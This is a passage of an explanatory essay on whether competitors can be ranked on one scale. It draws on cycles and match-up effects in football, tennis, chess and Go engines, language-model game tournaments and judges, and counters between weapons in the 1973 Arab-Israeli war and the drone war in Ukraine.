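Van Ours (2026), in *Circular Triads of Overperformance in Top European Football Leagues*, searched four leagues over eight seasons for groups of three clubs whose results could not be explained by giving each club a single strength. Eleven clubs in each league played every season, which gives 165 groups per league. The search found 12 significant groups in England, 12 in Germany, 8 in Italy and 7 in Spain. At the 5% level used, chance alone should give about 8 per league, or 33 in all, so the total of 39 is only slightly higher than expected.

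Most of the 39 are not cycles either. By the points van Ours lists, each club took more points than the next in only three of them. A fourth appears to qualify, but its printed figures do not add up to the printed total. One of the three is Inter Milan, Napoli and Juventus. Inter led Napoli by 8 points over 16 matches, Napoli led Juventus by 4, and Juventus led Inter by 8. With three points for a win, each margin equals between one and three wins.

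The three sides created chances of almost equal quality, as estimated from the position and type of every shot. The cycle came from how often the shots went in. Van Ours suggests that players who have often lost to an opponent come to expect defeat and then perform worse. Luck is a simpler explanation, since a search for groups with unusual results will mostly find those with unusually lucky finishing.

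Baseball offers some evidence for real match-up effects. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) adds a set of match-up levels to the Bradley-Terry model and assigns each pair of teams to one. Van Ours reports that allowing for such effects improved predictions over nine American League seasons.

The studies differ most in what they adjust for.

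| Study | Sample | Adjusts for |
|---|---|---|
| Clegg and Cartlidge | 1,310 tennis professionals, 2012–2025 | Recent form, surface, importance of the tournament |
| *Head-to-Head Effects* | Men's tennis, pairs with at least two meetings | Recent form, surface |
| Tennis Abstract | Men's tennis since 1996, pairs with at least five meetings | Official ranking only |
| Lee and Chen | 1,958 StarCraft II and 723 tennis professionals | Nothing beyond the players' results |
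| Van Ours (four leagues) | 44 football clubs, 2017–2025 | Season |

Clegg and Cartlidge also added each player's date of birth, height, weight and handedness to their model, but none of these improved it. The table suggests that little else helps to predict a match once a study adjusts for form and surface. In chess, Bertrand and colleagues' analysis of strong Lichess players, described earlier, found mainly transitive results.

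### Chess engines

An engine on fixed hardware does not age, tire or prepare for an opponent, and testers can make it play as many games as they like. If style alone could make a lower-rated player consistently beat a higher-rated one, this should be easiest to see in games between engines.

Public rating lists are not designed to detect whether particular engines beat one another against the rating order. On 16 May 2026 the blitz list of the volunteer group CCRL (2026) covered 1,961,809 games among 2,782 programs, or about half a game for every possible pair. The list can place Stockfish 17.1 at 3792 with a margin of only 10 points because it pools results against many rivals, which averages out any effect against one of them. Where match-up effects exist, an engine's rating depends partly on which opponents the testers choose, according to Hamilton and colleagues' result.

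Smaller lists can spread games more evenly across pairings. SCCT (2021), a hobbyist's list, had 23 engines with 440 games each, or 20 games per pairing if all pairs met equally often. If draws are as common as on CCRL's list, a 20-game score between equal engines has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points either way. A match-up effect of 115 rating points could fall within that margin. Detecting an effect of 20 points would take more than 600 games per pairing.

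Testing conditions remove some match-up effects. CCRL starts its games from a general opening book of up to 12 moves, and SCCT drew its openings at random and had the engines switch colours. An engine tested this way cannot steer every game into positions that suit it, as Kramnik did with the Berlin Defence. The ratings are fairer as a result, but they are a weaker guide to how the engines would do if they chose their own openings. Switching colours matters because White scored 54.6% on CCRL's list, an advantage of about 32 rating points. SCCT also excluded engines that were too similar to one another, which limits the distortion that near-copies cause.

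Draws shrink the rating gaps between engines. In CCRL's games, 45.9% were draws, and the share is higher between the strongest programs at slow speeds. Suppose one engine beats another ten times, loses twice and draws 88 games. Its 54% score corresponds to a lead of 28 rating points. Without the draws, it won ten games of twelve, which corresponds to a lead of 280 points. A participant in the TalkChess thread *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?* describes a rating of this kind, in which drawn games are replayed until somebody wins. The order of two engines can therefore be very reliable even when their ratings are close.

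Hardware and thinking time also affect ratings. Stockfish 17.1 is rated near 3800 in blitz and near 3600 in slower games. The blitz rating is higher because the two lists use separate pools of results and shorter games produce fewer draws, which widens the rating gaps, not because the engine plays better with less time. An engine that gains more than its rivals from extra processors may also rank above them on one machine and below them on another. A table that mixed results from both machines would then contain a reversal unrelated to style.

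Go has clearer cases of engines whose results contradict their ratings. In the cycle of two AlphaGo variants and Zen described earlier, two of the three pairings went against the Elo forecast, by the equivalent of about 210 and 125 rating points. But DeepMind had built those variants by leaving parts out of a stronger program, so their skills were unusually uneven.

LeelaQueenOdds is a version of the chess engine Leela built to play without its queen against people. It wins most of its games, even against strong players who can easily beat Stockfish when Stockfish gives up its queen. In normal chess, Stockfish is the stronger engine. Playing the best moves against a strong opponent is a different skill from setting problems for a human who is far ahead, so which engine ranks higher depends on the skill the game requires.

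### How large a gap has to be

The lower-rated player is the true favourite whenever the match-up effect in his favour is larger than the rating gap. Assuming that match-up effects follow a bell curve with the 70-point standard deviation from *Head-to-Head Effects* gives a rough estimate of how often this should happen.

| Rating gap | Favourite's expected score without a match-up effect | Pairings in which the lower-rated player is the true favourite |
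|---|---|---|
| 50 points | 57% | 24% |
| 100 points | 64% | 8% |
| 150 points | 70% | 1.6% |
| 200 points | 76% | 0.2% |

On these figures, reversals are common between neighbours in the rankings and negligible beyond a gap of about 200 points. Kasparov's 77-point lead over Kramnik falls in the range where roughly one pairing in seven would be reversed. The 70-point estimate is probably too high, because correcting for match-ups improved forecasts so little. If half of it came from form or luck, reversals would be negligible at a gap of 100 points. The estimate also comes from tennis, and nobody has measured the same quantity for elite chess.

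An upset alone does not show a reversal of the rating order. According to CNRS News, a player rated 500 points higher scores about 95%, so the weaker player still takes about one point in twenty without any special advantage.

The bell curve describes opponents who learned to play against everybody. It would not predict an opponent trained to beat one particular player, such as the adversary that beats KataGo but loses to amateurs.

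## Do today's AI models rank on one scale, within a game and across tasks?

Chess engines play only chess, so their ratings can't show whether a single scale covers different tasks. A language model can play any game described to it in text. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared models from five companies at three games on a platform run by Kaggle, a data-science competition site. The models were among the strongest available in February 2026 and played without special training or tools.

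| | Chess | Poker | Werewolf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 11 | 10 | 8 |
| Players per game | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Amount of play | 40 games per pair | 20,000 hands per pair | 31,472 games in all |

In chess, a model that proposes an illegal move gets three more attempts before it loses the game. Poker is two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. To reduce the effect of luck, each pair plays every sequence of 100 hands twice and swaps cards the second time. During a sequence, a model sees the full history, including the opponent's private cards from finished hands, so it can learn the opponent's habits.

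In Werewolf, a party game of deception, two of the eight players are secretly werewolves. Each night they remove one other player, and each day everyone debates and votes to remove a suspect. The villagers win by removing both werewolves, and the werewolves win once they make up half of the remaining players.

The next table shows the eight models that played all three games. Chess ratings are relative to the weakest model, DeepSeek V3.2, which is set at zero. The poker score is the number of big blinds won per 100 hands, and the Werewolf score is a rating in percentage points based on win rates in each role.

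| Model | Chess | Poker | Werewolf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1325 | −15.2 | +0.10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1297 | +5.5 | −0.36 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | +46.6 | −1.12 |
| Grok 4 | 773 | +27.1 | −5.28 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 632 | −19.2 | −5.23 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | −94.9 | −6.78 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | +17.6 | −1.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 | +12.8 | −3.67 |

Within each game the order is fairly clear. When the researchers started the chess games from 20 popular openings instead of the normal position, only the top two models, which were 10 points apart, changed places. In Werewolf, the models ranked in the same order under several ways of counting wins.

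The order of the eight models changes a lot between games. Gemini 3 Pro is first at chess and Werewolf but sixth at poker. A rank correlation is 1 when two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. It is 0.62 between chess and Werewolf, 0.21 between poker and Werewolf, and 0.02 between chess and poker. These figures are rough because there are so few models, but chess rank was a poor predictor of poker rank.

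### Cycles within a game

GPT-5.2 beat every rival at poker, winning between 57% and 76% of its matches against each. OpenAI's o3, which did not play Werewolf, lost only to GPT-5.2. Neither model can belong to a cycle, because each member of a cycle must lose to another member.

GPT-5 mini's results are harder to fit into a ranking. It lost the most chips by far, yet it won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro and 55% against Gemini 3 Flash. Playing style probably explains this. GPT-5 mini raised 98% of its hands when it acted first. Gemini 3 Pro folded to 44% of such raises and re-raised only 6%, so it gave up many small pots. Grok 4 re-raised 57% of the time and won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini.

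In poker, GPT-5 mini beat the two Gemini models and lost to the other seven. If either Gemini won most of its matches against one of those seven, that Gemini, its opponent and GPT-5 mini form a three-way cycle. Neither Gemini did so against GPT-5.2 or o3, so the poker results avoid a cycle only if neither beat Grok 4, Grok 4.1 Fast, either Claude model or DeepSeek V3.2. That would be surprising for Gemini 3 Flash, which made a profit overall.

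It is still possible, though, because profits and match wins can differ. Grok 4 came third on chips despite having a winning record against only three of its nine opponents, because its wins were large. A poker cycle in match wins therefore need not be a cycle in chips, and anyone claiming that one model beats another has to specify which measure they mean.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues counted cycles only in Werewolf. For each pair of models, they compared how often each one outscored the other in the same game. They found no cycles in the full set of 31,472 games. Random samples of 1,000 games contained about two cycles on average, while random samples as large as the full set contained 0.05.

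Chance cycles behave this way when the models have a true order. Even the small samples were mostly orderly. Eight models form 56 groups of three, and about 14 of those groups would be cycles if coin flips decided every pairing.

The result may not extend to two-player games. A Werewolf player wins or loses with its team, so one model's record against another averages over six other players. That average could hide an advantage one model has over a particular rival, as can happen when chess researchers pool players into rating bands.

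### Fifty new card games

A second tournament, with only two players per game, found a similar pattern. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) used a program to generate betting games with hidden cards. Every game has new rules, so a model cannot have memorised how to play it. Nine models played 50 of these games in April and May 2026, and every model met every other. Three more joined in September, each against three to five opponents. In all, the models played 40,412 matches of one deal each, with no memory of earlier deals.

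The average chip margins between the nine original models contain no cycles among the 84 possible groups of three, where coin flips would have produced about 21. The September models add 14 groups of three in which every pair met, and five of these are cycles, slightly more than the three or four that coin flips would produce. In one, GPT-5.4 outscored Gemini 3.1 Pro by 0.20 chips a game, Gemini 3.1 Pro outscored GPT-6 Astra by 0.05, and GPT-6 Astra outscored GPT-5.4 by 0.02.

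None of the five apparent cycles is good evidence of a real one. Each includes at least one result that goes against the overall ranking, and none of the six such results in the tournament differed significantly from an even score. The simplest explanation is that the strongest models were nearly equal and chance decided which of them finished ahead.

Counter-strategies were also unlikely to appear under this design, because a model that sees only one deal cannot learn an opponent's habits. Game Arena's poker players had up to 100 hands to learn them.

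Shadarevian and colleagues also solved 27 of the 50 games exactly and had ten models play against the equilibrium strategy. The five strongest broke even, while the three weakest lost 0.88 chips a deal. A program that exploited single errors by the strongest models, and assumed they played perfectly everywhere else, would gain only about 0.06 chips a deal. The models' full exploitability may be higher, partly because the strongest ones almost always chose the same move in the same situation instead of randomising. If the strongest models are as close to equilibrium as these results suggest, any cycle among them in these games must be weak. The test does not cover the hardest games, which separate the models most, because they are too large to solve.

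The ranking here also depends on whether it counts chips or deals won. The main ranking uses chips because the models were instructed to win as many as possible. Ranking by deals won favours models that win often by small amounts, and its rank correlation with the main ranking is 0.77.

### Models with different profiles

Two models with the same average can earn it in different games. To find out where each model did well, Shadarevian and colleagues measured five properties of every game without using any results from language models:

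- how many different situations a player can face
- how much the best move depends on what happens later in the deal
- how much the best move depends on who the opponent is
- how much a player gains by planning around its own cards
- how much a small departure from the best move costs.

They then estimated how each model's strength changed as each property increased. Of the 60 estimates, covering 12 models and five properties, 11 were statistically significant, and six of those concerned the dependence on later play. Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google, gained 0.19 chips a game for each standard deviation increase in how much private cards mattered.

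Most of the variation came from changes in the size of the gap between strong and weak models. The gap between the best and worst models was 1.8 chips a game in the third of games where later play mattered least, 3.0 in the middle third, and 5.0 in the third where it mattered most. This is compatible with a single ranking in which the gaps between models widen in harder games.

Some ranks did change with the difficulty of the games. GPT-6 Astra, the tournament's leader, ranked eighth of twelve on the easiest third of the games, by a combined measure of difficulty, and first on the hardest third. Its exact ranks are uncertain because it had played only a few opponents, but a test made up only of easy games would have placed it in the lower half.

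### Two ways to compare models across tasks

One way to compare models is to call A more capable than B only if A is at least as good as B at every task and better at one or more. This rule requires no judgement about which tasks matter, but it produces only a partial order, because it cannot rank two models when each is better than the other at some task.

The rule ranks 12 of the 28 pairs among the eight Game Arena models. GPT-5.2 ranks above the five models other than the two Geminis. Each Gemini ranks above Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 mini, but the two are not ranked against each other. If the orders in the three games were unrelated, the rule would rank only about seven pairs, so the orders are somewhat related. The number of ranked pairs would probably shrink with more games, since one reversal is enough to leave a pair unranked. With ten unrelated tasks, the rule would rank only one pair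 in 512. Noise reduces the number further, because a single unlucky result can also leave a pair unranked.

The other way is to average the scores, which ranks every pair. If A is at least as good as B on every task and better on at least one, A ranks higher with any positive weights. For the other 16 pairs, the order depends on the weights.

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro are one such pair. Their scores are in different units, so they need converting before averaging. A common method is to count how many standard deviations each score is above or below the group average, here the average of the eight models.

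| | Chess | Poker | Werewolf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.45 | −0.32 | 1.25 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.48 | 1.22 | 0.75 |

The next table shows how three choices of weights change the result.

| Weights for chess, poker and Werewolf | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, 20%, 40% | 1.02 | 0.74 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| Equal | 0.79 | 0.82 | GPT-5.2, barely |
| 25%, 50%, 25% | 0.52 | 0.92 | GPT-5.2 |

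If chess and Werewolf share the remaining weight equally, GPT-5.2 leads only when poker's weight is above about 32%. Equal weighting is only one option, and it gives poker a third, slightly above that threshold. Adding a second board game and keeping the weights equal would lower poker's share to a quarter and probably put Gemini 3 Pro in front.

Converting scores to common units also affects how much each game counts. GPT-5 mini's heavy losses at poker widen the spread of poker scores, which shrinks every other poker gap after conversion. Without GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.2's lead over Gemini 3 Pro under equal weights grows from 0.02 to 0.46, although neither model's play has changed.

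Another option is to let a formula choose the weights. Game Arena does this for the roles in Werewolf, where a model might be a good werewolf but a poor Seer (the villager who can check one player's role each night). The formula gives more weight to the roles in which pairs of models differ most. Researchers no longer choose a weight for each role, but they still decide that the roles that separate the models should matter most. The weights also depend on which models are in the group.

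### Evidence for a common factor

If a single underlying ability, which statisticians call a common factor, explained nearly all the differences in models' scores, the models would rank in nearly the same order on every task. Almost any weighted average of the scores would then give that order, so the choice of weights would hardly matter.

Shadarevian and colleagues provide the best evidence for a common factor in these games. They built six new non-betting games, including a board game, a market and a negotiation. In each, ten models ranked in much the same order as in the original tournament, with rank correlations between 0.66 and 0.88. Pooling the six games raised the correlation to 0.95.

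The tournament also predicted the new results better than LMArena did. LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a leaderboard that ranks models by people's votes between two anonymous models' answers. Researchers often use it to measure general ability. Among models with the same LMArena standing, the tournament ranking still had a correlation of 0.90 with the new games. This supports the idea of a common strategic ability that is distinct from general ability, at least as people's votes measure it.

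They also ran a factor analysis, which looks for one pattern that accounts for as much of the variation as possible. The method first removed each model's average strength, so it analyzed only how each model's results varied from game to game. The leading factor explained 38% of that variation, not 38% of how well models play overall. In this shared pattern, strong models gain and weak ones lose in the same games. After the researchers removed this pattern, they found no significant similarity between the ups and downs of any two models.

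A separate calculation compares the differences between models' averages with each model's departures from its own average in particular games. After correcting for noise, the variance of the departures was about a third as large as the variance between models. Without Llama 3.3 70B, by far the weakest model, the ratio was about two thirds, with a wide margin of error (0.14 to 1.31).

This dependence on Llama may help explain why Game Arena found so little agreement between chess and poker. Models that range from weak to the strongest will rank in much the same order on almost any task. Game Arena chose only leading models, and among these, differences in training could matter more than overall ability. Shadarevian and colleagues' games also came from one program and may have more in common than chess and poker do. The evidence fits a common factor that separates strong models from weak ones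 but does not reliably order models near the top.

### Cycles in votes and verdicts

Games have rules that decide the winner, but most comparisons between language models rely on a judge, either a person or another model. A cycle in the verdicts can therefore come from the judge instead of the models.

Pooling votes can create cycles even if every judge is consistent, as in Condorcet's example from the first section. The same can happen with subjects such as coding, writing and mathematics in place of his three groups of people, if the models rank in a different order in each subject. The cycle then reflects real differences between the models, and ranking them separately for each subject removes it.

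Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Inclusion Arena*, compared votes from Chatbot Arena with votes from their own platform, where people choose between models' answers while using ordinary apps. They fitted a disc game to both sets. The models' consistency was similar on their own platform, as Elo assumes, but varied more on Chatbot Arena, which they take as a sign that Chatbot Arena's data are closer to a cyclic game.

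The comparison is weak evidence of cycles, because a disc game can have very unequal consistencies and still be fully transitive, as Bertrand and colleagues showed. The researchers also run the platform that came out better. Of their votes, 98% came from a single app in which people chat with fictional characters, while Chatbot Arena's users ask about anything they like. That mix of subjects could produce the difference even if Chatbot Arena collects votes soundly. Tang and colleagues rejected the Bradley-Terry model for such votes, but that does not establish cycles either.

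Inconsistency in the judge is easiest to see when the judge compares the same few items in every combination. If it prefers answer A to B, B to C and C to A on a single question, no difference between subjects can explain the cycle, because there is only one. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, use a measure of this kind of inconsistency from the 1940s. If n items each meet once, the number of three-way cycles is

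n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − the sum over all items of w(w − 1)/2,

where w is the number of other items an item beats. The first part counts all groups of three. In a group without a cycle, exactly one item beats the other two, so the sum counts those groups, and what remains are the cycles. Dividing by the largest possible number of cycles and subtracting the result from 1 gives a score between 0 and 1. A judge with no cycles scores 1, and one that flips coins over a long list scores close to 0.

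Pokharel and colleagues point out that a judge can score 1 and still be useless. If it shuffles the list at random each time and answers from that order, it never contradicts itself within a run but gives a different ranking on the next. A judge that always gives the same cyclic answers is perfectly consistent across runs.

One study tested three language models as judges of people, not of other AI systems. The models decided who most needed help among homeless households and emergency patients. Llama was always the most consistent within a run, Qwen was the most consistent between runs, and DeepSeek was often in the middle on both. In simulations where the judge's errors followed the Bradley-Terry model, consistency rose as the list grew longer, but the real judges' consistency levelled off. Random errors around a single scale of need, at least of the kind that Bradley-Terry describes, therefore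 do not fully explain the real judges' cycles.

Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, propose a way to reduce such cycles in model leaderboards. They reword each question several times, have a judge compare all the models' answers to every version, discard the versions whose verdicts contain too many cycles, and compute ratings from the rest.

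This filter should produce steadier rankings, but it makes the leaderboard a poor test of whether the models have a single order. Cycles are most likely where the answers are about equally good, so the filter may mostly keep questions on which the models clearly differ. It also works question by question, so it would not remove the cycle between coding, writing and mathematics, where the verdicts on each question are consistent. To find the source of a cycle, a researcher can have the judge compare identical answers again and rank the models separately for each subject. A cycle that changes when the judge repeats the comparison comes from noise, one that persists within a single question comes from how the judge compares answers, and one that appears only when subjects are pooled comes from the models' different strengths.

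## Do weapons and defences counter one another in circles?

Nobody adjusts real weapons to keep a war balanced, so war is a good place to look for counters that no designer put there. These counters can form a cycle, in which each weapon stays in use because it is worth having as long as somebody fields the one it counters, or a succession, in which each new weapon permanently displaces the one before it. Both patterns begin with a weapon, a counter to it, and a counter to that counter. They differ in whether armies still have a use for the older weapons afterwards.

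The bayonet is a clear case of one weapon succeeding another. Until the late seventeenth century, musketeers needed pikemen beside them to keep cavalry away. In the 1690s European armies adopted the socket bayonet, a blade that fits on a musket without blocking the barrel. Infantry could now hold off cavalry without pikes, and for the next 150 years they carried only muskets and bayonets, according to House (1984), in *Toward Combined Arms Warfare*, a US Army history. Fortifications also changed by succession. *The Military Revolutions of the Hundred Years' War* describes how gunpowder artillery reversed the defenders' long advantage. Engineers later responded with low, thick walls and never went back to the high walls that the guns had beaten.

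### How the arms of an army cover one another

Modern armies still use infantry, tanks, artillery and air defence together, although each has a known counter. Combined arms is the practice of using them so that the strengths of one make up for the weaknesses of another.

| Arm | What threatens it when it fights alone | Who deals with the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks | Infantry with anti-tank missiles | Infantry and artillery |
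| Infantry | Tanks, and gunfire in the open | Tanks and artillery |
| Artillery | Attackers who get close, and aircraft | Infantry, tanks and air defence |
| Air defence | Tanks that reach its launchers | Infantry and tanks |

House distinguishes between adding more of the same effect, such as mortars to artillery, and combining different effects to give the enemy a dilemma. His example is a minefield within range of the defender's guns, which achieves more than the mines or the guns would alone. Attackers who stop to clear the mines come under fire, and those who avoid them have to go somewhere else.

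Combining several kinds of weapon is expensive. The slowest part of a force can set the pace for all of it, so the infantry, guns and supply vehicles need nearly the same mobility and armour as the tanks. Officers also have to learn to coordinate the different arms, which have to train together.

### Tanks without infantry in Sinai, October 1973

In the June 1967 war, Israel destroyed 304 Egyptian aircraft on the ground, and its tanks drove across the Sinai desert to the Suez Canal with little or no infantry. Gawrych's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War* describes how the Israeli army then prepared to win the same way again. It converted infantry brigades to tanks and neglected artillery, relying on aircraft instead.

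Egypt prepared a counter to that army. On 6 October 1973 its infantry crossed the canal with shoulder-fired rockets and Saggers, missiles that a soldier steers through a trailing wire. A dense network of anti-aircraft missiles and guns protected the crossing. According to the CIA's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (1975), Israel had 293 tanks in Sinai that day, and about half were out of action within 36 hours.

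The next table shows four attacks from the first ten days, with Gawrych's figures.

| Date | Attacker | Force | Tanks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 October, late morning | Israel | About 25 tanks, without infantry, air cover or enough artillery | 18 |
| 8 October, afternoon | Israel | About 25 tanks, with another tank battalion giving covering fire | 18 |
| 14 October | Egypt | Four armoured brigades and one mechanised infantry brigade | About 250 |
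| Night of 15 October | Israel | 97 tanks, with infantry and paratroops in half-tracks | 56 |

The Israelis changed their tactics during the fighting. The CIA lists several methods they tried:

1. One tank in each formation watched for missile launches and warned the others, which often had time to take cover.
2. Tanks fired at the launch point. A Sagger needs steering until it hits, so distracting the soldier who was steering it could make it miss.
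3. Tanks fired at places where missile teams might be hiding, which wasted ammunition.
4. Tanks stayed on the defensive and shot at Egyptian tanks from long range, where the Egyptians had trouble bringing their anti-tank weapons forward.
5. Tanks and infantry worked as a team. The infantry dealt with the missile teams, and the tanks dealt with enemy tanks.

The last method worked best overall. The CIA estimates that the new tactics had made the missile threat manageable within four or five days of the start of the war. The change was not uniform. Gawrych reports that General Ariel Sharon launched more counterattacks on 9 October, although the chief of staff wanted to avoid battles of attrition, and lost about 50 tanks.

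Egypt then made a similar mistake. Syria was losing on the other front and asked for help, so President Anwar Sadat ordered an advance on 14 October. His commanders objected that the troops would have to leave the protection of their air defences. The Egyptian tanks crossed open ground towards Israelis in prepared positions, and Egypt lost more tanks that day than in the whole war up to then. The CIA puts the losses lower, at about 200 tanks. Gawrych says some of the Israeli defenders had American TOW anti-tank missiles that day, but the CIA says the missiles arrived too late for the war proper. So it is unclear how much new weapons contributed to the Egyptian defeat.

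On the night of 15 October Israel began its own crossing of the canal. Its tanks were to destroy Egypt's anti-aircraft missile batteries from the ground so that Israeli aircraft could support the army again. Modern War Institute's *Penetrate, Disintegrate, and Exploit* (2024) lists the break-up of air-defence networks among the main features of this counteroffensive. Combined arms made the attack possible, but even with infantry, the first brigade lost more than half its tanks in a night.

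### Did the weapons of 1973 form a cycle?

The crossing suggests a cycle in which air defences keep aircraft away, aircraft destroy exposed tanks, and tanks overrun air defences. The evidence for the first link is good, although the air defences mainly disrupted air attacks. The CIA found that Israel lost aircraft at a lower rate than in 1967, but its pilots could no longer linger over the battlefield and strike whatever the army needed. The Israeli plan relied on tanks overrunning the air defences.

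The link between aircraft and tanks is the weakest. By the CIA's count, other tanks hit 90% of the Arab tanks destroyed in the war, so aircraft can have destroyed few of them. The same count weakens the claim that missiles beat tanks, because tanks also accounted for at least 75% of Israel's destroyed tanks. House argues that a weapon may not be the best way to defeat its enemy counterpart, because the two share most of their strengths and weaknesses, but in 1973 tanks usually were the best way to defeat tanks.

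The war meets one condition for a cycle, because none of the weapons displaced another. The tactic of sending unsupported tanks against massed infantry did disappear, and the CIA thought it unlikely that any large modern army would try it again. House warns against drawing general lessons from these wars, since Israel faced a narrow range of terrain and threats.

### Why counters punish specialists most

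A cycle among weapons becomes a cycle among armies only if each army relies on one weapon. Israel had both tanks and aircraft, so it could use tanks against the missile batteries that were keeping its aircraft away. Similarly, most civilisations in Age of Empires IV can train all three types of soldier in the game's triangle, so they need not rely on one.

An army that fields every type is like a player who mixes rock, paper and scissors, because no single counter can defeat it, but it can do better than break even. Its commander can find out what the enemy has and send the right type against it, while an enemy with only tanks can't change. The types also make one another more effective, as mines and guns do, which doesn't happen in rock, paper, scissors.

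If two armies both field every type of weapon, neither has a gap the other can exploit, and the stronger one should usually be the one that has more or better-trained troops or adjusts faster. The CIA drew a similar conclusion about the 1973 war, calling the need for a balanced force reassuring for Israel because flexible use of mobile forces was Israel's greatest advantage over its enemies. The missiles had upset the expected order of strength for a few days, and adaptation restored much of it.

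### Radio, jamming and fibre in Ukraine

Small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through the drone's camera and usually crashes into the target, have become one of the main weapons of the war in Ukraine. The Australian Army Research Centre estimates that Ukraine produced about 5,000 drones in 2022 and 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025. Ukrainian forces used about 10,000 a month in 2024 and more than 200,000 a month in 2025.

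Most FPV drones receive their commands by radio, so a defender can jam them. One answer is a control link that switches frequency automatically. According to GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war*, Ukrainian links of this kind have held up well against Russian jamming, which mostly floods many frequencies with noise.

Pilots can also avoid jamming by controlling drones through a fibre-optic cable. Russia was the first to do this with FPV drones, which has made it harder for Ukraine to defend its supply routes near the front, according to *Russian Drone Warfare* (2025). The Sagger was also guided by wire, but drone cables can now be 50 kilometres long, so tank crews can't protect themselves by shooting at the pilot. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, says these drones are also harder to detect.

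Defenders have found only partial counters to fibre-optic drones. The Atlantic Council lists physical barriers, radar, acoustic sensors, experimental AI detection systems and, as a last resort, shotguns. Other drones can cut the cable by flying across it, and Euromaidan Press' *China's fiber optics just made Ukraine's drone advantage disappear* (2025) reports that most systems therefore carry a backup radio.

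Fibre has not displaced radio, partly because of its price. The Kyiv Independent reports that a 50-kilometre spool of cable has risen from about $300 to about $2,500, while a complete radio drone can cost as little as $350. The next table shows when the cable is worth buying if a fibre drone costs $350 plus the spool and jamming is the only difference between the two types.

| Price of a spool | Radio drones for the price of one fibre drone | Share of radio drones that jamming must stop before fibre is the better buy |
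|---|---|---|
| $300 | 1.9 | 46% |
| $2,500 | 8.1 | 88% |

Shorter spools cost less, and a shortage of pilots would favour fibre, because each wasted flight uses a pilot's time. But the table shows how the choices can form a cycle. Heavy jamming makes fibre worth its price. If everyone switched to fibre, defenders would gain little from jammers and might give them up. Cheap radio drones would then be the better buy, and jamming would become useful again. So jamming can help defenders even when it stops few drones, because it forces the other side to buy the expensive kind.

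The price rise hurt Ukraine less than Russia because Ukraine relies much less on fibre, although both import most of their cable from China. This is another case of a specialised force suffering more than one with alternatives, though the cause here was a market price rather than enemy action.

Some changes in the drone war are successions, in which a new method replaces an old one. A simple radio link on a fixed frequency, for example, is unlikely to remain useful against an enemy who jams it. With long-range attack drones, the two sides compete over cost. Russia sends cheap decoys along with its armed drones to make Ukraine use up expensive air-defence missiles, and Ukraine has looked for cheaper ways to shoot them down. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that F-16 pilots use cannon and low-cost rockets to save missiles. According to the British think tank RUSI, Western-made fighters had shot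 down well over 2,500 of these drones by August 2026.

### How long a counter takes to appear

In an article from CEPA, a think tank on European security, the war correspondent David Kirichenko estimates that each side in Ukraine typically needs a few months to counter the other's latest change, and at times only a few weeks. This is his judgement, not a measurement. The Israeli tank crews adapted within days in 1973, but they only had to use their existing weapons differently, whereas new cameras, radios and cables have to be manufactured.

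LSE IDEAS (2026), a publication of the foreign-policy centre at the London School of Economics, argues that speed mainly determines who wins, and that the winner is the side that innovates faster than its enemy can adapt. Speed could produce a ranking even if every weapon has a counter. Suppose each side introduces a new weapon every four months, and one side needs one month to counter each new weapon while the other needs three. The faster side then faces an uncountered weapon a quarter of the time, and the slower side three quarters of the time.

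The advantage of adapting faster lasts only until the other side catches up. Air University's *The Allure of Technology* notes that Russia copied Ukraine's cheap and inventive methods and in some cases overtook it. It argues that when both sides adapt quickly, wars between similar forces tend to become contests of attrition, which favour the side with more to spend. Brull (2026), chief executive of the materials company FibreCoat, likewise describes a war in which each side has answered every drone innovation by the other with one of its own. Rapid adaptation by both sides removes many advantages of design, so which side is stronger can come to depend on resources.

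### Attack, detection and patch

In computer security, typically an attacker finds a flaw in a program, a defender detects the attack, and the developer publishes a patch that removes the flaw. The attack then stops working on every machine that installs the patch unless someone undoes the repair, so attack and defence over any single flaw form a sequence rather than a circle.

Old attacks keep working because many people install patches late. In March 2017 Microsoft patched a flaw in Windows. Two months later the WannaCry program used that flaw to spread to unpatched computers in about 150 countries and lock their owners' files. Publishing a patch can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw.

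Attackers and defenders of computer memory have responded to each other with new methods. Attackers used to place their own instructions in a program's memory and trick the program into running them. Operating systems responded by refusing to run instructions from the parts of memory that hold data. Attackers then strung together pieces of the program's own code. Operating systems began loading that code at random addresses so attackers would not know where the pieces were.

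No circle formed because defenders kept all the earlier protections. These were easy to leave on, so an attacker could not return to the first method once defenders had turned to the latest one. Attack and defence tend to keep advancing in this way when old defences are easy to keep. A circle is possible when defenders must choose among defences, as armies do with jammers and barriers. Both need people, money and transport, so an army that buys more of one has less of the other.

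Attackers can exploit software flaws, steal passwords or deceive employees, and a security team that concentrates on one of these has less time for the others. All three methods remain in use, as we would expect in a cycle, but this is weak evidence because they would also remain in use if there were too few defenders to stop any of them. The experiment with language model agents described earlier, in which continued learning helped the defence, fits a moving front better than a cycle.

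### Biddle's argument about how forces are used

Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, thinks that people overestimate the effect of weapons. In *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (2023), he calls the changes in that war evolutionary. According to a summary by the Saltzman Institute, a research centre at Columbia, he argues that differences in how armies use technology often matter more than changes in the technology, and that both sides in Ukraine have adapted in ways that greatly reduced the effect of new equipment. The results therefore look more like those of the world wars than the equipment would suggest.

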